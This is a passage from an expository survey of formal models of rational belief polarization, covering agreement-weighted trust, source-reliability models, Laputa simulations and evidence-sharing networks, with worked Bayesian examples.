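Jansson also describes how a bundle of beliefs can become a signal of group membership. When people who believe one claim usually believe two others, a listener who hears the first will assume the rest. This would make Weatherall and O'Connor's account easier to apply outside a model. Real people don't know one another's credences on every question, as the model's agents do, but a person who can guess a stranger's whole bundle from a single opinion can roughly estimate how far apart their beliefs are.

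### Factions among people who do not distrust each other

Bundles of beliefs can also form without the distrust that Weatherall and O'Connor's model relies on. Freeborn (2024), in *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs*, modelled ideal reasoners who receive the same evidence and never have to decide whether to trust one another. They agree on how every claim bears on every other and differ only in their starting credences. Their beliefs can still grow further apart and become correlated, which Freeborn calls factionalization.

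Freeborn uses the example of a barometer. People have credences about whether the air pressure is low and whether the barometer is reliable. He assumes that a reliable barometer gives a low reading with probability 0.9 when the pressure is low and 0.1 when it is high. For a barometer that is systematically wrong, these probabilities are reversed.

With these numbers, Bayes' rule gives the following changes when four people see the same low reading:

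| Person | Credence that the pressure is low | Credence that the barometer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.60 → 0.81 | 0.80 → 0.85 |
| Ben | 0.40 → 0.65 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| Clara | 0.60 → 0.35 | 0.20 → 0.26 |
| David | 0.40 → 0.19 | 0.20 → 0.15 |

The two beliefs are uncorrelated at the start, but after one reading their correlation is 0.99. Although all four people have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, Anna and Ben now think the pressure is low and the barometer works, while Clara and David think the opposite on both points.

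Freeborn found the same pattern in a simulation of 40 agents who received 20 pieces of uncertain evidence about the reading. When he added beliefs about what type of barometer it was and whether that type was reliable, a population of 60 split into four factions.

He suggests that trust in science could play the barometer's role in real disputes. Someone who thinks scientific institutions are reliable will tend to accept their findings on both vaccines and climate change, and someone who doesn't may doubt both. A weakness of the analogy is that it requires some people to treat a scientific finding as a reason to believe its opposite. Clara and David treat a low reading as evidence of high pressure because they think the barometer is systematically wrong. If they thought a faulty barometer was no better than a coin toss, the reading would make all four people more confident that the pressure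 was low.

Freeborn also proves that such reasoners should expect shared evidence to bring their beliefs as a whole, including the connections between them, closer together. If their opinions on the separate questions still spread out, they should expect those opinions to become correlated. Surprising evidence can produce exceptions. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) shows that people who learn from public information by Bayes' rule can move to opposite extremes on every issue while their views across issues become more aligned. So neither polarization nor bundling proves that anyone has reasoned badly or refused to listen.

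### Telling the explanations apart

The two accounts differ on what further evidence would do. Freeborn's factions would merge if they received enough evidence to settle all their beliefs, including those about the barometer, but more evidence on a single point might drive them further apart. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, good evidence on one question would settle it if it came from people the sceptics trusted.

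Surveys offer a weaker test. If trust in science explains why views on two subjects go together, those views should have little connection among people with equal trust in science. Jansson cites a 2022 study by Latkin and colleagues in which concern about climate change and concern about Covid-19 were still associated after accounting for ideology and trust in science. This counts against trust in science as the whole explanation, but another background belief or a general tendency to worry could still link the two concerns. An imperfect measure of trust would also leave some of the association unexplained.

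A bundle's history can also help show whether it formed by accident. If bundles form by accident, different communities should combine the same beliefs in different ways. Jansson notes that conservative leaders such as Margaret Thatcher voiced strong concern about climate change in the 1970s and 1980s, before the issue became associated with the left. But he suggests that regulation and carbon pricing may have suited left-wing platforms better from the start, in which case the bundle was not entirely accidental.

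An experiment could separate the accounts more cleanly by giving participants identical data on a factual question from someone who agreed or disagreed with them about an unrelated subject. If they learned less from the person who disagreed, trust would depend on agreement, as Weatherall and O'Connor assume. Another group would get the same data directly from an instrument. If this group's beliefs still moved apart and became correlated, differences in their background beliefs would be the more likely cause.

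Even a clear effect of the messenger would be ambiguous, because a participant might believe that people who are wrong about the unrelated subject tend to judge evidence poorly in general. That background belief would connect the two questions, and if it is true, she has good reason to discount what they tell her.

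## Whether rational agents would trust in this way

O'Connor and Weatherall defend agreement-weighted trust as justifiable, though not as rational for the individual. They start from the need to judge sources. Most scientists ignore the evidence of known quacks, and someone who accepted every result without considering its source might be acting irresponsibly. For example, if Jill's uncle believes that quartz in the ground will align her aura, and she thinks this is nonsense, she has reason to doubt his claim to have documents about a politician having 46 journalists killed.

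A common way of scoring credences supports part of this argument, although O'Connor and Weatherall don't use it. The error of a credence is the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If Jill's credence is 0.3, she expects an error of 0.21 for herself, 0.30 for a colleague at 0.6 and 0.57 for a colleague at 0.9. The error she expects from a colleague always equals her own expected error plus the square of the difference between their credences. So unless she treats other people's opinions as evidence, she can't expect anyone to be more accurate than a person who agrees with her exactly.

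But Ian is reporting data, and a person with an inaccurate opinion can still run a sound experiment. The uncle's belief about quartz counts against his documents because it is almost certainly false and a careful person would have noticed. The trust rule also applies in much less clear cases. When m = 2, an agent who thinks there is a 45% chance that B is better completely ignores a colleague who puts that chance at 95%.

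The rule may also count Jill's own view twice. Her doubts about B already hold down her conclusion, because Bayes' rule starts from her prior odds. Under the trust rule, the same doubts make her discount Ian's evidence. If they came from an early run of bad results, those results count once in her starting odds and again in the discount. But a surprising report can be a sign of a careless source, so her opinion of B may rightly affect how much she trusts Ian. To find out by how much, one has to write down what Jill believes about Ian's reporting and apply Bayes' rule.

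### The trust rule as ordinary Bayesian updating

O'Connor and Weatherall consider this approach in a footnote. Jill could have credences about how likely Ian is to report a result if it occurred and if it didn't, and then use Bayes' rule when he reports it. They thought this would require many arbitrary choices and lead to a formula much like their own. They also say one can always work backwards from their formula to the beliefs about Ian that it implies, but they don't describe a source that fits the formula. The derivation below is not in their paper.

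Suppose Jill thinks that Ian reports his real result with probability 1 − w. With probability w he reports a result that has nothing to do with his experiment, drawn at random from Jill's own predictions. He then comes up with result E as often as she expected E to occur, so:

P(report of E if H) = (1 − w) × P(E if H) + w × P(E)

P(report of E) = (1 − w) × P(E) + w × P(E) = P(E)

Bayes' rule multiplies her old credence in H by the first probability and divides by the second. Since P(H) × P(E if H) ÷ P(E) is the credence she would reach if she were sure of the result, this gives:

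new credence = (1 − w) × Bayesian posterior + w × old credence

This is exactly the trust rule. The probability that E occurred, given the report, is also 1 − w × (1 − P(E)), which is O'Connor and Weatherall's formula for P′(E).

The sceptic at 0.3 who hears about seven successes in ten from the enthusiast at 0.6 applies a discount of 0.6, so she thinks there is a 40% chance that the report is genuine. Seven successes have a probability of 0.215 if B is better and 0.042 if it is worse, which gives them an overall probability of 0.094 for her. If the report is not genuine, she gives it that same probability of 0.094 whether B is better or worse. Combining the two cases, the report has a probability of 0.143 if B is better and 0.074 if it is worse. The likelihood ratio is 1.94, instead of the 5.06 she would use if she trusted him fully, and it raises her credence from 0.3 to 0.45, the same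 result as under the trust rule.

So a person with these beliefs about Ian would be right to update in this way. For a given w, the rule doesn't count her opinion twice. But the beliefs are strange, because Jill has to think that Ian's invented results follow her predictions, while a listener with a different credence has to think they follow that listener's own predictions. Other reporting habits would produce the same update, since the formula only requires the sceptic to think Ian is about eight times as likely to report seven successes when he got them as when he didn't.

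The anti-updating version requires Jill to distrust Ian more. His report can lower the probability she assigns to a result only if she thinks he is more likely to report that result when it didn't occur than when it did.

Two features of the rule remain unjustified. The first is that disagreement alone determines w. Jill ignores Ian's methods, his record on other questions and how he formed his opinion. In the simulations, where everyone is equally reliable, the distance between two agents does not indicate the quality of their data.

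The other is that agents never learn about a source from its reports. Invented results look just like the real ones Jill expects, so whatever Ian reports, the probability that he invented it stays at w. A sceptic who gives B a 0.27 chance of being better expects about 4.5 successes in ten trials, while an honest enthusiast reports six on average. After a hundred reports she ought to conclude that B is better or that his reports are wrong in some way she hadn't imagined, but under the trust rule she draws no conclusion from them once his belief is far enough from hers.

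### Learning about a source from what it reports

In 2003, the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann set out a model in which a listener judges a claim and its source together. As Henderson and Gebharter describe it in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, a source is either reliable or unreliable. A reliable source always reports correctly whether the claim is true, while an unreliable one says it is true with a fixed probability a, whatever the facts. The listener starts with two independent credences, h that the claim is true and r that the source is reliable.

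Suppose a listener has credence h = 0.3 in a claim and credence r = 0.5 that a source is reliable, and an unreliable source would say the claim is true with probability a = 0.4, whether or not it is. The source says the claim is true. This report has probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 3.5, so the listener's credence in the claim rises from 0.3 to 0.60. Her credence that the source is reliable falls from 0.50 to 0.43, because she gave a reliable source a 0.3 probability of making this report and an unreliable one 0.4.

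She has learned from the source but now trusts it less. A listener who started with the same trust in the source but gave the claim a probability of 0.7 would move to 0.89 on the claim and 0.64 on the source's reliability. The report lowers her trust in the source and raises the other listener's, but both now think the claim more likely. Their prior opinions of the claim affect what they conclude about the source but not how strongly the report supports the claim, because the likelihood ratio for the claim depends only on r and a.

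Trust can also recover. Suppose the same source gives a second positive report, and an unreliable source would have picked its second answer independently of its first. The first listener's confidence then rises to 0.76 in the claim and 0.65 in the source, because an unreliable source would give two positive answers only 16% of the time. Even a listener whose initial confidence in the claim was 0.05 would reach 0.84 after five positive reports. Her trust in the source would fall to 0.11 after the first report and rise to 0.83 by the fifth. O'Connor and Weatherall's sceptics cannot regain trust this way, because they never count a colleague's consistency in his favour.

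In Bovens and Hartmann's simple model, a reliable source never makes a mistake, and an unreliable one is useless rather than misleading. Henderson and Gebharter's analysis leaves out repeated reports from one source, which other models cover. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn compared several of these models in *Formal models of source reliability* (2020) and concluded that important questions about how people ought to judge sources remained open.

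### Sources that may be worse than useless

Olsson's *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (2013) allows for misleading sources. He used Laputa, a program he developed with Staffan Angere. In Laputa, a network of inquirers consider whether a single claim, p, is true. They may investigate for themselves, and they send one another messages for or against p.

In Laputa, a source's reliability is the probability that its message is correct. It can lie anywhere between 0, for a source that is always wrong, and 1, for a source that is always right. An inquirer doesn't know this number, so she spreads her credence over the possible values. Her average, T, determines how a message in favour of p affects her:

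new odds = old odds × T ÷ (1 − T)

A message against p divides the odds by the same factor. If T is 0.5 the message has no effect, and if T is below 0.5 she treats it as evidence for the opposite. Each message also changes her trust. Messages that fit her opinion raise it, and messages that conflict with her opinion lower it:

| | Message fits her opinion | Message conflicts with her opinion |
|---|---|---|
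| Source trusted (T above 0.5) | Opinion strengthens, trust rises | Opinion weakens, trust falls |
| Source distrusted (T below 0.5) | Opinion weakens, trust rises | Opinion strengthens, trust falls |

Olsson follows two sincere inquirers who both start out leaning towards p but distrust each other, with an average trust of 0.38. Each argues for p, and each takes the other's argument as evidence against it. Their credences fall, but the first inquirer still believes p firmly enough to keep arguing for it. These arguments lower the second's credence until she begins to argue against p. The first now treats her arguments as evidence for p. They end up certain of opposite answers and trust each other even less than at the start.

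Olsson found that in larger groups, people who started on the same side usually stayed together if their trust matched their colleagues' behaviour. Trusting groups of sincere people became more confident of their shared opinion, and so did distrustful groups of insincere people. Groups typically split when sincere people distrusted one another or when insincere people trusted one another. The evidence for these splits is partly informal, because the program didn't record each group's final beliefs, so Olsson relied on the individual groups it displayed during the runs.

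Olsson concludes that even ideally rational inquirers can end up divided. But his inquirers treat their sources as independent. After a few rounds of discussion, people repeat conclusions they partly took from each other, yet the listener still counts every message as new evidence. Olsson defends this as a useful simplification and as roughly what real people do by default, but an ideal reasoner would allow for the overlap.

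### The dispute over what divides Laputa's inquirers

In *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents*, Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018) tested how often such splits occur by simulating groups of 50 inquirers whose own investigations gave the right answer about 60% of the time on average. They varied the inquirers' starting opinions and their trust in themselves and others. In *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, Olsson (2020) reports that the tests eventually covered 285 kinds of group. All of them polarized to some degree, and most polarized completely, with one camp certain that p was true and the other certain that it was false.

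Pallavicini and colleagues then looked for the cause of the polarization by removing possible causes one at a time. Switching off trust updating slowed polarization but didn't stop it, although they had to collect the data for this test by hand and warn that it has less statistical weight than their main results. Stopping inquirers from repeating a message without new evidence didn't prevent polarization either, and dense networks were not the cause. A Bayesian who reaches a credence of 0 or 1 can never change her mind, but this only makes an existing split permanent and doesn't explain how it arose.

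Pallavicini and colleagues concluded that Laputa's inquirers fail to respond to higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well one has judged the evidence. If a colleague as careful as Jill reaches the opposite conclusion, one of them has probably made a mistake, and it could be Jill. In Laputa, she can trust her colleague less, but she never trusts herself less because of what he says. Pallavicini and colleagues therefore doubt that Bayesian updating of this kind captures everything that rationality requires.

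Olsson replied that this can't be the cause. In his 2013 simulations nobody investigated anything during the discussion, and the groups still split. If Jill isn't gathering evidence, lowering her trust in her own investigations makes no difference to her beliefs. He attributes the splits to two other features of the model. Inquirers respond to a message according to whether they expected it, and they allow for sources that are systematically wrong. When a source supports p, someone who believes p and trusts the source becomes more confident, while someone who doubts p and thinks the source is systematically wrong becomes more doubtful.

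His reply works against the rule he takes Pallavicini and colleagues to propose, in which disagreement lowers a person's trust in her own investigations. It is less effective against the broader idea, because Jill could also respond to disagreement by becoming less sure of the opinion she already holds, which would affect her beliefs even if she never investigated again. Two people who each moved halfway towards the other would agree immediately. Pallavicini and colleagues gave no exact rule, so neither side has tested what higher-order evidence would do in Laputa.

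Bovens and Hartmann's model supports the second half of Olsson's diagnosis. In it, sources are never systematically wrong, and a single report always moves every listener in the same direction. But people who hear conflicting reports can split even if no source is systematically wrong.

### When differences in trust are enough

Henderson and Gebharter worked out when two people who use Bovens and Hartmann's model will show belief polarization. In their example, two jurors, Alice and Bob, hear one witness say that the defendant is guilty and a second, independent witness say that he isn't. Alice starts with a credence of 0.75 in his guilt and gives the first witness a 60% chance of being reliable and the second a 40% chance. Bob starts at 0.25 and swaps the two reliability estimates. If an unreliable witness has a 40% chance of saying "guilty" (a = 0.4), the testimony raises Alice's credence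 to 0.87 and lowers Bob's to 0.20.

Alice gives more weight to the first witness and Bob to the second, but they formed these views before anyone testified, so neither has treated a witness worse for disagreeing with them. If they had swapped their starting opinions about the defendant but kept their views of the witnesses, the same testimony would have brought them closer together, with Alice at 0.43 and Bob at 0.70. If both had started at 0.5, they would have moved apart, with Alice at 0.69 and Bob at 0.43.

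Henderson and Gebharter conclude that in these models a difference in trust can produce belief polarization by itself, but a difference of opinion about the claim never can. People who trust both sources equally all move in the same direction, whatever their starting opinions. Even in the most favourable case, when a = 0.5, only a quarter of the possible combinations of trust lead to polarization. Henderson and Gebharter admit that the mechanism doesn't fit the best-known experiment on belief polarization very well, because its participants had no prior reason to trust one of the two studies they read more than the other.

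However, a past disagreement could create the difference in trust. Suppose Alice's credence in some claim is 0.7 and Bob's is 0.3, and both give each of two sources an even chance of being reliable. An unreliable source answers at random. The first source supports the claim and the second denies it. Alice now trusts the first source more than the second, and Bob does the reverse. On an unrelated question, where both start with a credence of 0.5, the first source again says yes and the second no. If reliability carries over between questions, Bayes' rule takes Alice to 0.63 and Bob to 0.37. Applied this way, the model produces the beginnings of a faction even though both follow the rules of rational inference.

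Henderson and Gebharter's conclusion conflicts with one of Olsson's examples. In his 2020 paper, Mary's credence in p is 0.75 and John's is 0.25. The same source repeatedly tells them that p is true. Both start with the same neutral trust in it, averaging 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first message changes neither credence, but it raises Mary's trust to 0.51 because it fits her view and lowers John's to 0.49. The second message therefore moves their credences further apart, and more repetition can keep widening the gap.

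An exact calculation gives a different answer. If p is true, the probability of two messages in favour of p is the average squared reliability, which is 0.26. If p is false, it is the average squared probability of error, which is also 0.26 because their trust is symmetrical around 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 1, so neither Mary nor John should change their opinion.

Laputa reaches a different result because it treats an inquirer's opinion of p and her opinion of the source as independent at every step, even though the first message makes them dependent. After that message, Mary has reason to think the source reliable if p is true and unreliable if p is false. Laputa keeps the rise in her average trust but not its dependence on whether p is true. Her opinion of p raises her trust in the source, and the extra trust then strengthens her opinion of p, so her own view counts twice.

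This doesn't undermine every split in Laputa. If Mary starts with an average trust of 0.54 and John with 0.46, a single message correctly raises her confidence from 0.75 to 0.78 and lowers his from 0.25 to 0.22. Pallavicini and colleagues also found splits when they switched trust updating off. Olsson argues that John and Mary can both be rational even though they can't both be right about the source, because rationality, on the usual Bayesian view, requires a person's beliefs to be coherent but not to start from any particular point.

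### Whether the agents could see it coming

The philosopher Kevin Dorst raises a different objection to Bayesian accounts of polarization in *Rational Polarization* (2023). He points out that people can often predict how their own opinions will shift. A student may correctly expect a particular university to make her more left-wing. A standard Bayesian can't expect her own credence to move in a particular direction, because the average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, must equal her present credence.

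In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a listener with a credence of 0.3 expects her credence after hearing a report to be 0.3 on average. She thinks there is a 35% chance of a positive report, which would raise it to 0.60, and a 65% chance of a negative one, which would lower it to 0.14. If she expected to end up higher, she would already have a reason to raise her credence. Dorst's explanation of predictable polarization relies on ambiguous evidence, where the rational response is unclear.

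His objection doesn't affect a model in which only an outside observer can foresee the split. On the Bayesian reading of O'Connor and Weatherall's rule, Jill gives each report the same probability as the result itself, so the expected change in her credence is zero. An observer who knows that B is better can predict that the enthusiasts will become more confident and that distant sceptics won't follow. A sceptic with a credence of 0.27 that B is better thinks it is probably worse, so she expects the enthusiasts to give it up after enough bad results. Even if she knew from simulations that communities like hers often split, she would still expect her own side to be right.

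The objection does apply to agents who ignore the pattern in a colleague's reports. When Jill anti-updates, each success that Ian announces makes her more sceptical. Once she has noticed that he nearly always announces successes, she can predict that she will become more sceptical still. A coherent Bayesian in that position would have to revise her expectations about Ian's reports, and therefore how she treats them as evidence about B. The trust rule doesn't allow for this.

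It also applies to Mary in Olsson's example. If the source says twice that p is true, Laputa raises her credence from 0.750 to 0.757. If it says twice that p is false, the first message lowers her trust in the source to 0.49, so the second counts in favour of p and her credence again ends at 0.757. If she knows that the source always repeats itself, she can predict before hearing it that it will confirm her opinion. John can likewise predict that his own opinion will be confirmed.

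None of these models explains how a rational person could foresee the drift in her own views, as Dorst's student does. If researchers expect a few more years among like-minded colleagues to make them more extreme, and do not plan to correct for this, then their beliefs are not changing through standard Bayesian updating alone.

### Rational individuals and irrational groups

Olsson goes further and argues that polarization can be good for the group. He measures a group's success by its members' average credence in the truth. Suppose p is true, and Mary starts with a credence of 0.75 in p and John with 0.10. As they listen to the source, she approaches 1 and he approaches 0, so their average rises from 0.425 to about 0.5. In a batch of simulations he calls typical, the average credence rose by 0.119 and the spread of opinion also grew.

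The benefit depends on how one measures success. By the squared error used earlier, Mary and John's average error rises from 0.44 to about 0.5, so the group does worse. Average credence hides John's growing confidence in a falsehood because Mary's gain outweighs it. It is also a poor measure for individuals, since anyone with a credence above 0.5 could expect to score better just by claiming to be certain.

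Polarization more often serves as an example of how individual and group rationality can diverge. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks argued in *The independence thesis* (2011) that rational individuals can form irrational groups and that irrational individuals can form rational ones. O'Connor and Weatherall report that the paper proved that, in models of this kind, some ways of exploring the options are best for an individual but not for the group, and vice versa. Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens had studied a similar tension in the division of scientific labour. A community may need some people to pursue an unpromising theory even though it would be rational for each person to choose the most promising one.

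O'Connor and Weatherall present their results as polarization among rational agents, but that description fits only loosely. Their splits last because w reaches 1. On the Bayesian reading, this means Jill is certain that Ian's report has nothing to do with his experiment, and ordinary disagreement can't justify such certainty. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, with h = 0.3 and a = 0.4, even a listener who gave the source one chance in a thousand of being reliable would have a credence above 0.5 in the hypothesis after eight positive reports in a row.

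However, she could reason perfectly and still never be persuaded if she suspected the source of a consistent slant. Let a = 1, so that an unreliable source always says the claim is true. She then can't tell from positive reports whether the source is slanted or honest. With h = 0.3 and r = 0.5, the first report raises her probability for the claim to 0.46, and further reports from that source don't change it. If she had to choose between two treatments, she would keep using the old one and learn nothing about the new one herself, while an honest colleague kept reporting that the new one was better. The two would remain divided even though both were rational, which fits the thesis more closely than agreement-weighted trust does.

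A second colleague could persuade her if she thought any slant he had was independent of the first colleague's. His positive report would then raise her credence from 0.46 to 0.63. If she thought the two were either both honest or both slanted, his report would not change her credence. Believers in chronic Lyme who suspect industry of swaying Steere and his collaborators may be in this second position, since a common interest could slant every study the group publishes.

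## What changes when the models' assumptions change

### A colleague with a fixed bias

Every agent in O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations is honest, so suspicion is usually a mistake. In *The problem of intransigently biased agents*, Holman and Bruner added an agent with an unshakeable bias to one of Zollman's communities of honest truth seekers. They concluded that this one agent prevents the community from ever converging on the truth.

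In the running example, suppose a firm that sells the old treatment always reports three successes in ten for B, whatever its trials find. Each report divides a trusting listener's odds by 5.06. An honest tester gets six successes in ten on average, which multiplies the odds by 2.25, so two average honest reports cancel one from the firm. A community with a single honest tester would soon give up B, and the firm's reports would keep it from returning to B. Three honest testers would outweigh the firm on average, but if bad luck made all three stop testing B, only the firm's reports would remain.

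In one of the two solutions Holman and Bruner explored, agents choose whom to trust. A listener can do this by checking how well each colleague's results fit her other evidence. Suppose Jill has tried B a hundred times and had 60 successes. One colleague shares her opinion of B exactly but reports ten successes in ten every time. If B succeeds 60% of the time, the chance of two such reports in a row is about 1 in 27,000, so she should suspect him. Under agreement-weighted trust, she would believe him completely and would discount a doubter who tried B and honestly reported six successes in ten, although the doubter's result fits hers perfectly.

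Judging by fit works less well for a listener who has an opinion but no data. If Jill had never tried B and gave it only a 0.05 chance of being better, she would consider a report of three successes in ten about four times as probable as a report of seven. She might then dismiss good news about B as suspicious. But she would still accept bad news about B from someone who favored it, whereas she would ignore that news if she based her trust on agreement.

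### Learning whom to consult

Inquirers can also base trust on a source's record. In *Self-Assembling Networks*, Barrett, Skyrms and Mohseni (2017) modelled inquirers who differ in ability and have to learn whom to ask. Each inquirer's reliability, the probability that her own observation is correct, is a random number between 0 and 1.

Each inquirer has an urn that starts with one ball for nature and one for every member of the community, including herself. When her turn comes, she draws a ball. If it represents nature, she makes an observation. If it represents a colleague, she asks him, and he can help only if he currently has the right answer. After a success she puts the ball back with another of the same kind, so she becomes more likely to use that source again. In a community of five, if she consulted one colleague successfully ten times and had no other successes, her chance of asking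 him on her next turn would rise from 17% to 69%.

The inquirers worked through 200 problems, with 100 rounds on each. In communities of 20, their average success rate was 0.786, compared with 0.5 for people who relied only on their own observations. The least reliable quarter gained the most, reaching 0.780 instead of the 0.125 expected if they had worked alone. The most reliable quarter did slightly worse than they would have alone, at 0.818 instead of 0.875, because they used some of their turns to ask others. Barrett and colleagues compare this loss to an insurance premium, since nobody knows at the start who the reliable observers are.

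The benefit shrank when people sometimes failed to learn from a colleague who had the right answer. In these simulations each inquirer succeeded in learning from such a colleague between 50% and 100% of the time, and the average success rate in communities of 20 fell to 0.647. Inquirers also became choosier, consulting the most reliable quarter of observers about eight times as often as the least reliable quarter, compared with about 1.4 times as often under perfect communication. An unreliable observer who asks the right people is a good source when communication is perfect, but when it is imperfect, each extra person an answer passes through adds a chance of error.

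Inquirers in this model trust a colleague more if consulting him works and less if it doesn't, without comparing his opinions with their own. The drawback is that they need to find out quickly whether an answer was right. A physician can see whether a patient recovers, but not whether the patient would have recovered anyway, and people who disagree about a rare catastrophe may have no successes or failures to compare.

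### When disagreement helps

Distrust of honest colleagues can occasionally protect a community from bad luck. In Zollman's example, two discouraging results made all four medical researchers give up the better treatment. Suppose the most hopeful researcher, whose credence in that treatment started at 0.66, had followed O'Connor and Weatherall's rule with m = 3. She would have discounted her colleague's report by 45%, because their starting credences differed by 0.15. She would have ended at 0.51 and run another experiment.

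Her distrust would keep a good treatment under study, but the same rule would make it hard for her to share what she learned. Once her credence passed 0.83, anyone who still preferred the old treatment would be too far from her view to listen to her. She might discover that the new treatment was better but never persuade her three colleagues.

The community needs what Zollman calls transient diversity. Its members should keep testing more than one option until they have learned enough about each, and then agree. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), he found that a community could maintain diversity either by limiting the flow of information or by starting with extreme beliefs. When he combined the two, the diversity lasted indefinitely and the community failed to converge on the truth.

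In his later survey, Zollman describes the same benefit in "landscape" problems, where a group searches among hundreds or thousands of options. The options are like points on a map, with height representing quality. On a rugged map, someone who always walks uphill may get stuck on a minor peak, and so may a whole group that gathers around its first good find. People who spread out are more likely to find the highest peak. In several experiments, volunteers in networks worked on problems of this kind, and limiting the information they shared sometimes improved the group's performance.

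Individuals left to themselves may explore too little, because someone who tries a doubtful option bears the loss if it fails, while everyone benefits from what she learns. Zollman lists several things that can keep people exploring, including sparse networks, stubborn opinions, confirmation bias and ignoring certain subcommunities. All of them preserve diversity by slowing agreement, and he warns that some are particularly likely to produce polarized communities.

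Temporary polarization can therefore help if it stops the community from dropping a good option too early. But during the delay some people go on using the worse option, and on an easy problem the delay brings little benefit. Permanent polarization adds no further exploration in the bandit problem, because the holdouts only use A. A lasting split is still better than a false consensus, because some people have the right answer, but the rest never benefit from their discovery.

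### Disagreeing about what the data show

In the bandit models described so far, everyone agrees how strongly a given result supports B, but scientists often disagree about this. They may accept the same measurements but assign them different Bayes factors (likelihood ratios). When Ignaz Semmelweis found that handwashing greatly reduced deaths from puerperal fever, he thought his observations were strong evidence for his hypothesis, but the medical community of the time thought they were weak evidence.

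In another bandit model, scientists polarize because they disagree about what evidence to expect if a hypothesis H is true. They share all their data, trust it completely, update by Bayes' rule and start with a credence of 0.5 in H. Each data point is either positive or negative. H is in fact true, so half the data points are positive in the long run. Everyone knows what share would be positive if H were false, for example 60%, but some scientists are badly wrong about the share to expect if H is true.

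Each round has three steps:

1. The whole community sees a new batch of data, and everyone updates.
2. Each scientist discusses how to read the data, but only with colleagues who are close to her both in their credence in H and in the share of positives they expect if H is true. She adopts the average of their expectations and her own. This is Hegselmann and Krause's confidence radius, applied to the reading of evidence.
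3. Anyone who has changed her reading goes back and reassesses all the earlier data.

The modellers illustrate the process with three scientists called Luke, Wilma and Heidi. The table shows how their rules work when exactly half the data points are positive. Only Wilma expects the right share of positives if H is true.

| | Positives expected if H is true | Credence in H after 10 data points | Credence in H after 100 data points |
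|---|---|---|---|
| Luke | 30% | 0.34 | 0.001 |
| Wilma | 50% | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Heidi | 70% | 0.34 | 0.001 |

Luke and Heidi both conclude that H is probably false, because 50% positives is closer to 60% than to the share either of them expects if H is true. Suppose people discuss the data only if their credences differ by at most 0.3 and their expected shares differ by at most 30 percentage points.

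After a batch of 10, Wilma is close enough to talk to both of the others. Luke averages his 30% with her 50% and now expects 40%, while Heidi's expectation falls from 70% to 60%. When they reassess the data, both return to a credence of 0.5. Another batch of 10, again half positive, raises Wilma's credence to 0.60 and leaves the other two at 0.5. Luke and Heidi are now close enough to talk to each other too, so all three average their expectations and settle on 50%. From then on they read the data correctly, and more data will convince them all that H is true.

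After a first batch of 100, Wilma's credence is almost 0.9 away from the others', so she talks to neither. Luke and Heidi agree that H is false, but their expected shares are 40 points apart and they don't talk to each other either. Nobody changes how they read the data, and each new batch makes all three more certain of what they already think.

More data makes polarization more likely here because it makes people surer of their opinions before they can discuss how to interpret it. Under agreement-weighted trust, by contrast, a sceptic was better off hearing an enthusiast's results all at once.

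In simulated communities of 50 scientists, run 500 times for each combination of settings, the effect was strong only when people would discuss the data with colleagues whose expected shares differed from theirs by up to 20 to 40 points. Most of the harm came from increasing the batch from 5 data points to 25. If people tolerated larger differences, Luke and Heidi could talk to each other even when Wilma couldn't reach them, and their opposite errors averaged out to about the right answer. This depends on the assumption that the community's initial readings scatter evenly around the correct one. If most scientists had made the same mistake, averaging would not correct it.

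In an analysis of nearly five million simulations, the spread of scientists' initial readings alone explained 23% of the variation in how often communities reached the right consensus, while batch size alone explained very little. Small batches could also delay agreement. In a few settings they made false consensus more common, because scientists who read the data correctly sometimes talked only to people who erred in one direction and adopted their error. The modellers suggest organizing discussions about what the evidence shows, rather than running smaller studies.

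Luke also misses an obvious warning because he only compares the two hypotheses with each other. Half of his 1,000 data points are positive, which is extremely improbable whether the true share is 30% or 60%. A careful scientist who saw this would start to doubt his assumptions.

### Evidence that never reaches the other side

People who interpret all evidence in the same way and distrust nobody can still become divided if they don't share all their evidence. Assaad and Hahn (2024), in *Rational Polarization*, simulated 50 agents who start with a credence of 0.5 and discuss a true hypothesis. There are ten pieces of evidence, some for the hypothesis and some against. Ten random agents start with one piece each, and the others start with none. In every round, an agent may pass one piece to its neighbours in the network. The agents never forget evidence or count the same piece twice, and they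 agree exactly on how strongly each piece counts for or against the hypothesis.

When agents passed on random pieces, or mostly the latest piece they had heard, everyone eventually had all ten and held the same credence. This happened in every run, however sparse the network, as long as it connected all the agents. Polarization appeared only when each agent shared just the piece she thought best supported her current position.

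For example, one neighbour has two pieces of evidence for the hypothesis, with likelihood ratios of 4 and 3, and another has two equally strong pieces against it, with ratios of 1/4 and 1/3. Their credences are 0.92 and 0.08. Each tells the other the strongest piece on their own side, which brings them to 0.75 and 0.25. Neither has changed sides, so each would offer the same piece again, which the other already knows. The conversation ends there, although sharing their second-best pieces would have brought both to 0.5.

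In the simulations, disagreement was greatest when each agent had only two neighbours and the evidence as a whole was evenly balanced. The gap between the highest and lowest credence was then about 0.9. It was 0.09 when each agent had 48 neighbours and the evidence was almost conclusive. The agents' opinions usually settled at many points along the scale instead of forming two extreme camps. Assaad and Hahn consider this more realistic than the complete splits that Laputa tends to produce.

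Assaad and Hahn argue that sharing only the best evidence can be reasonable, because communicating takes time and effort and people can't share everything they know. This defends how the agents share evidence better than how they respond to disagreement. If someone gives a neighbour her best evidence and sees that he still disagrees, she has reason to think he knows something she doesn't. She could ask what it is, or at least move some way towards his view, but the agents in the simulation do neither.

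In *Multi-Option Polarization*, Assaad extended the model to questions with more than two possible answers, exactly one of which is right. He kept the evidence equally strong as he added options, so a piece of evidence for an option always doubled its odds against each of the others. In one set of simulations, 50 agents each drew 5 pieces of evidence at random from a pool of 50. In another, they started with one piece each and shared only their best evidence across a network.

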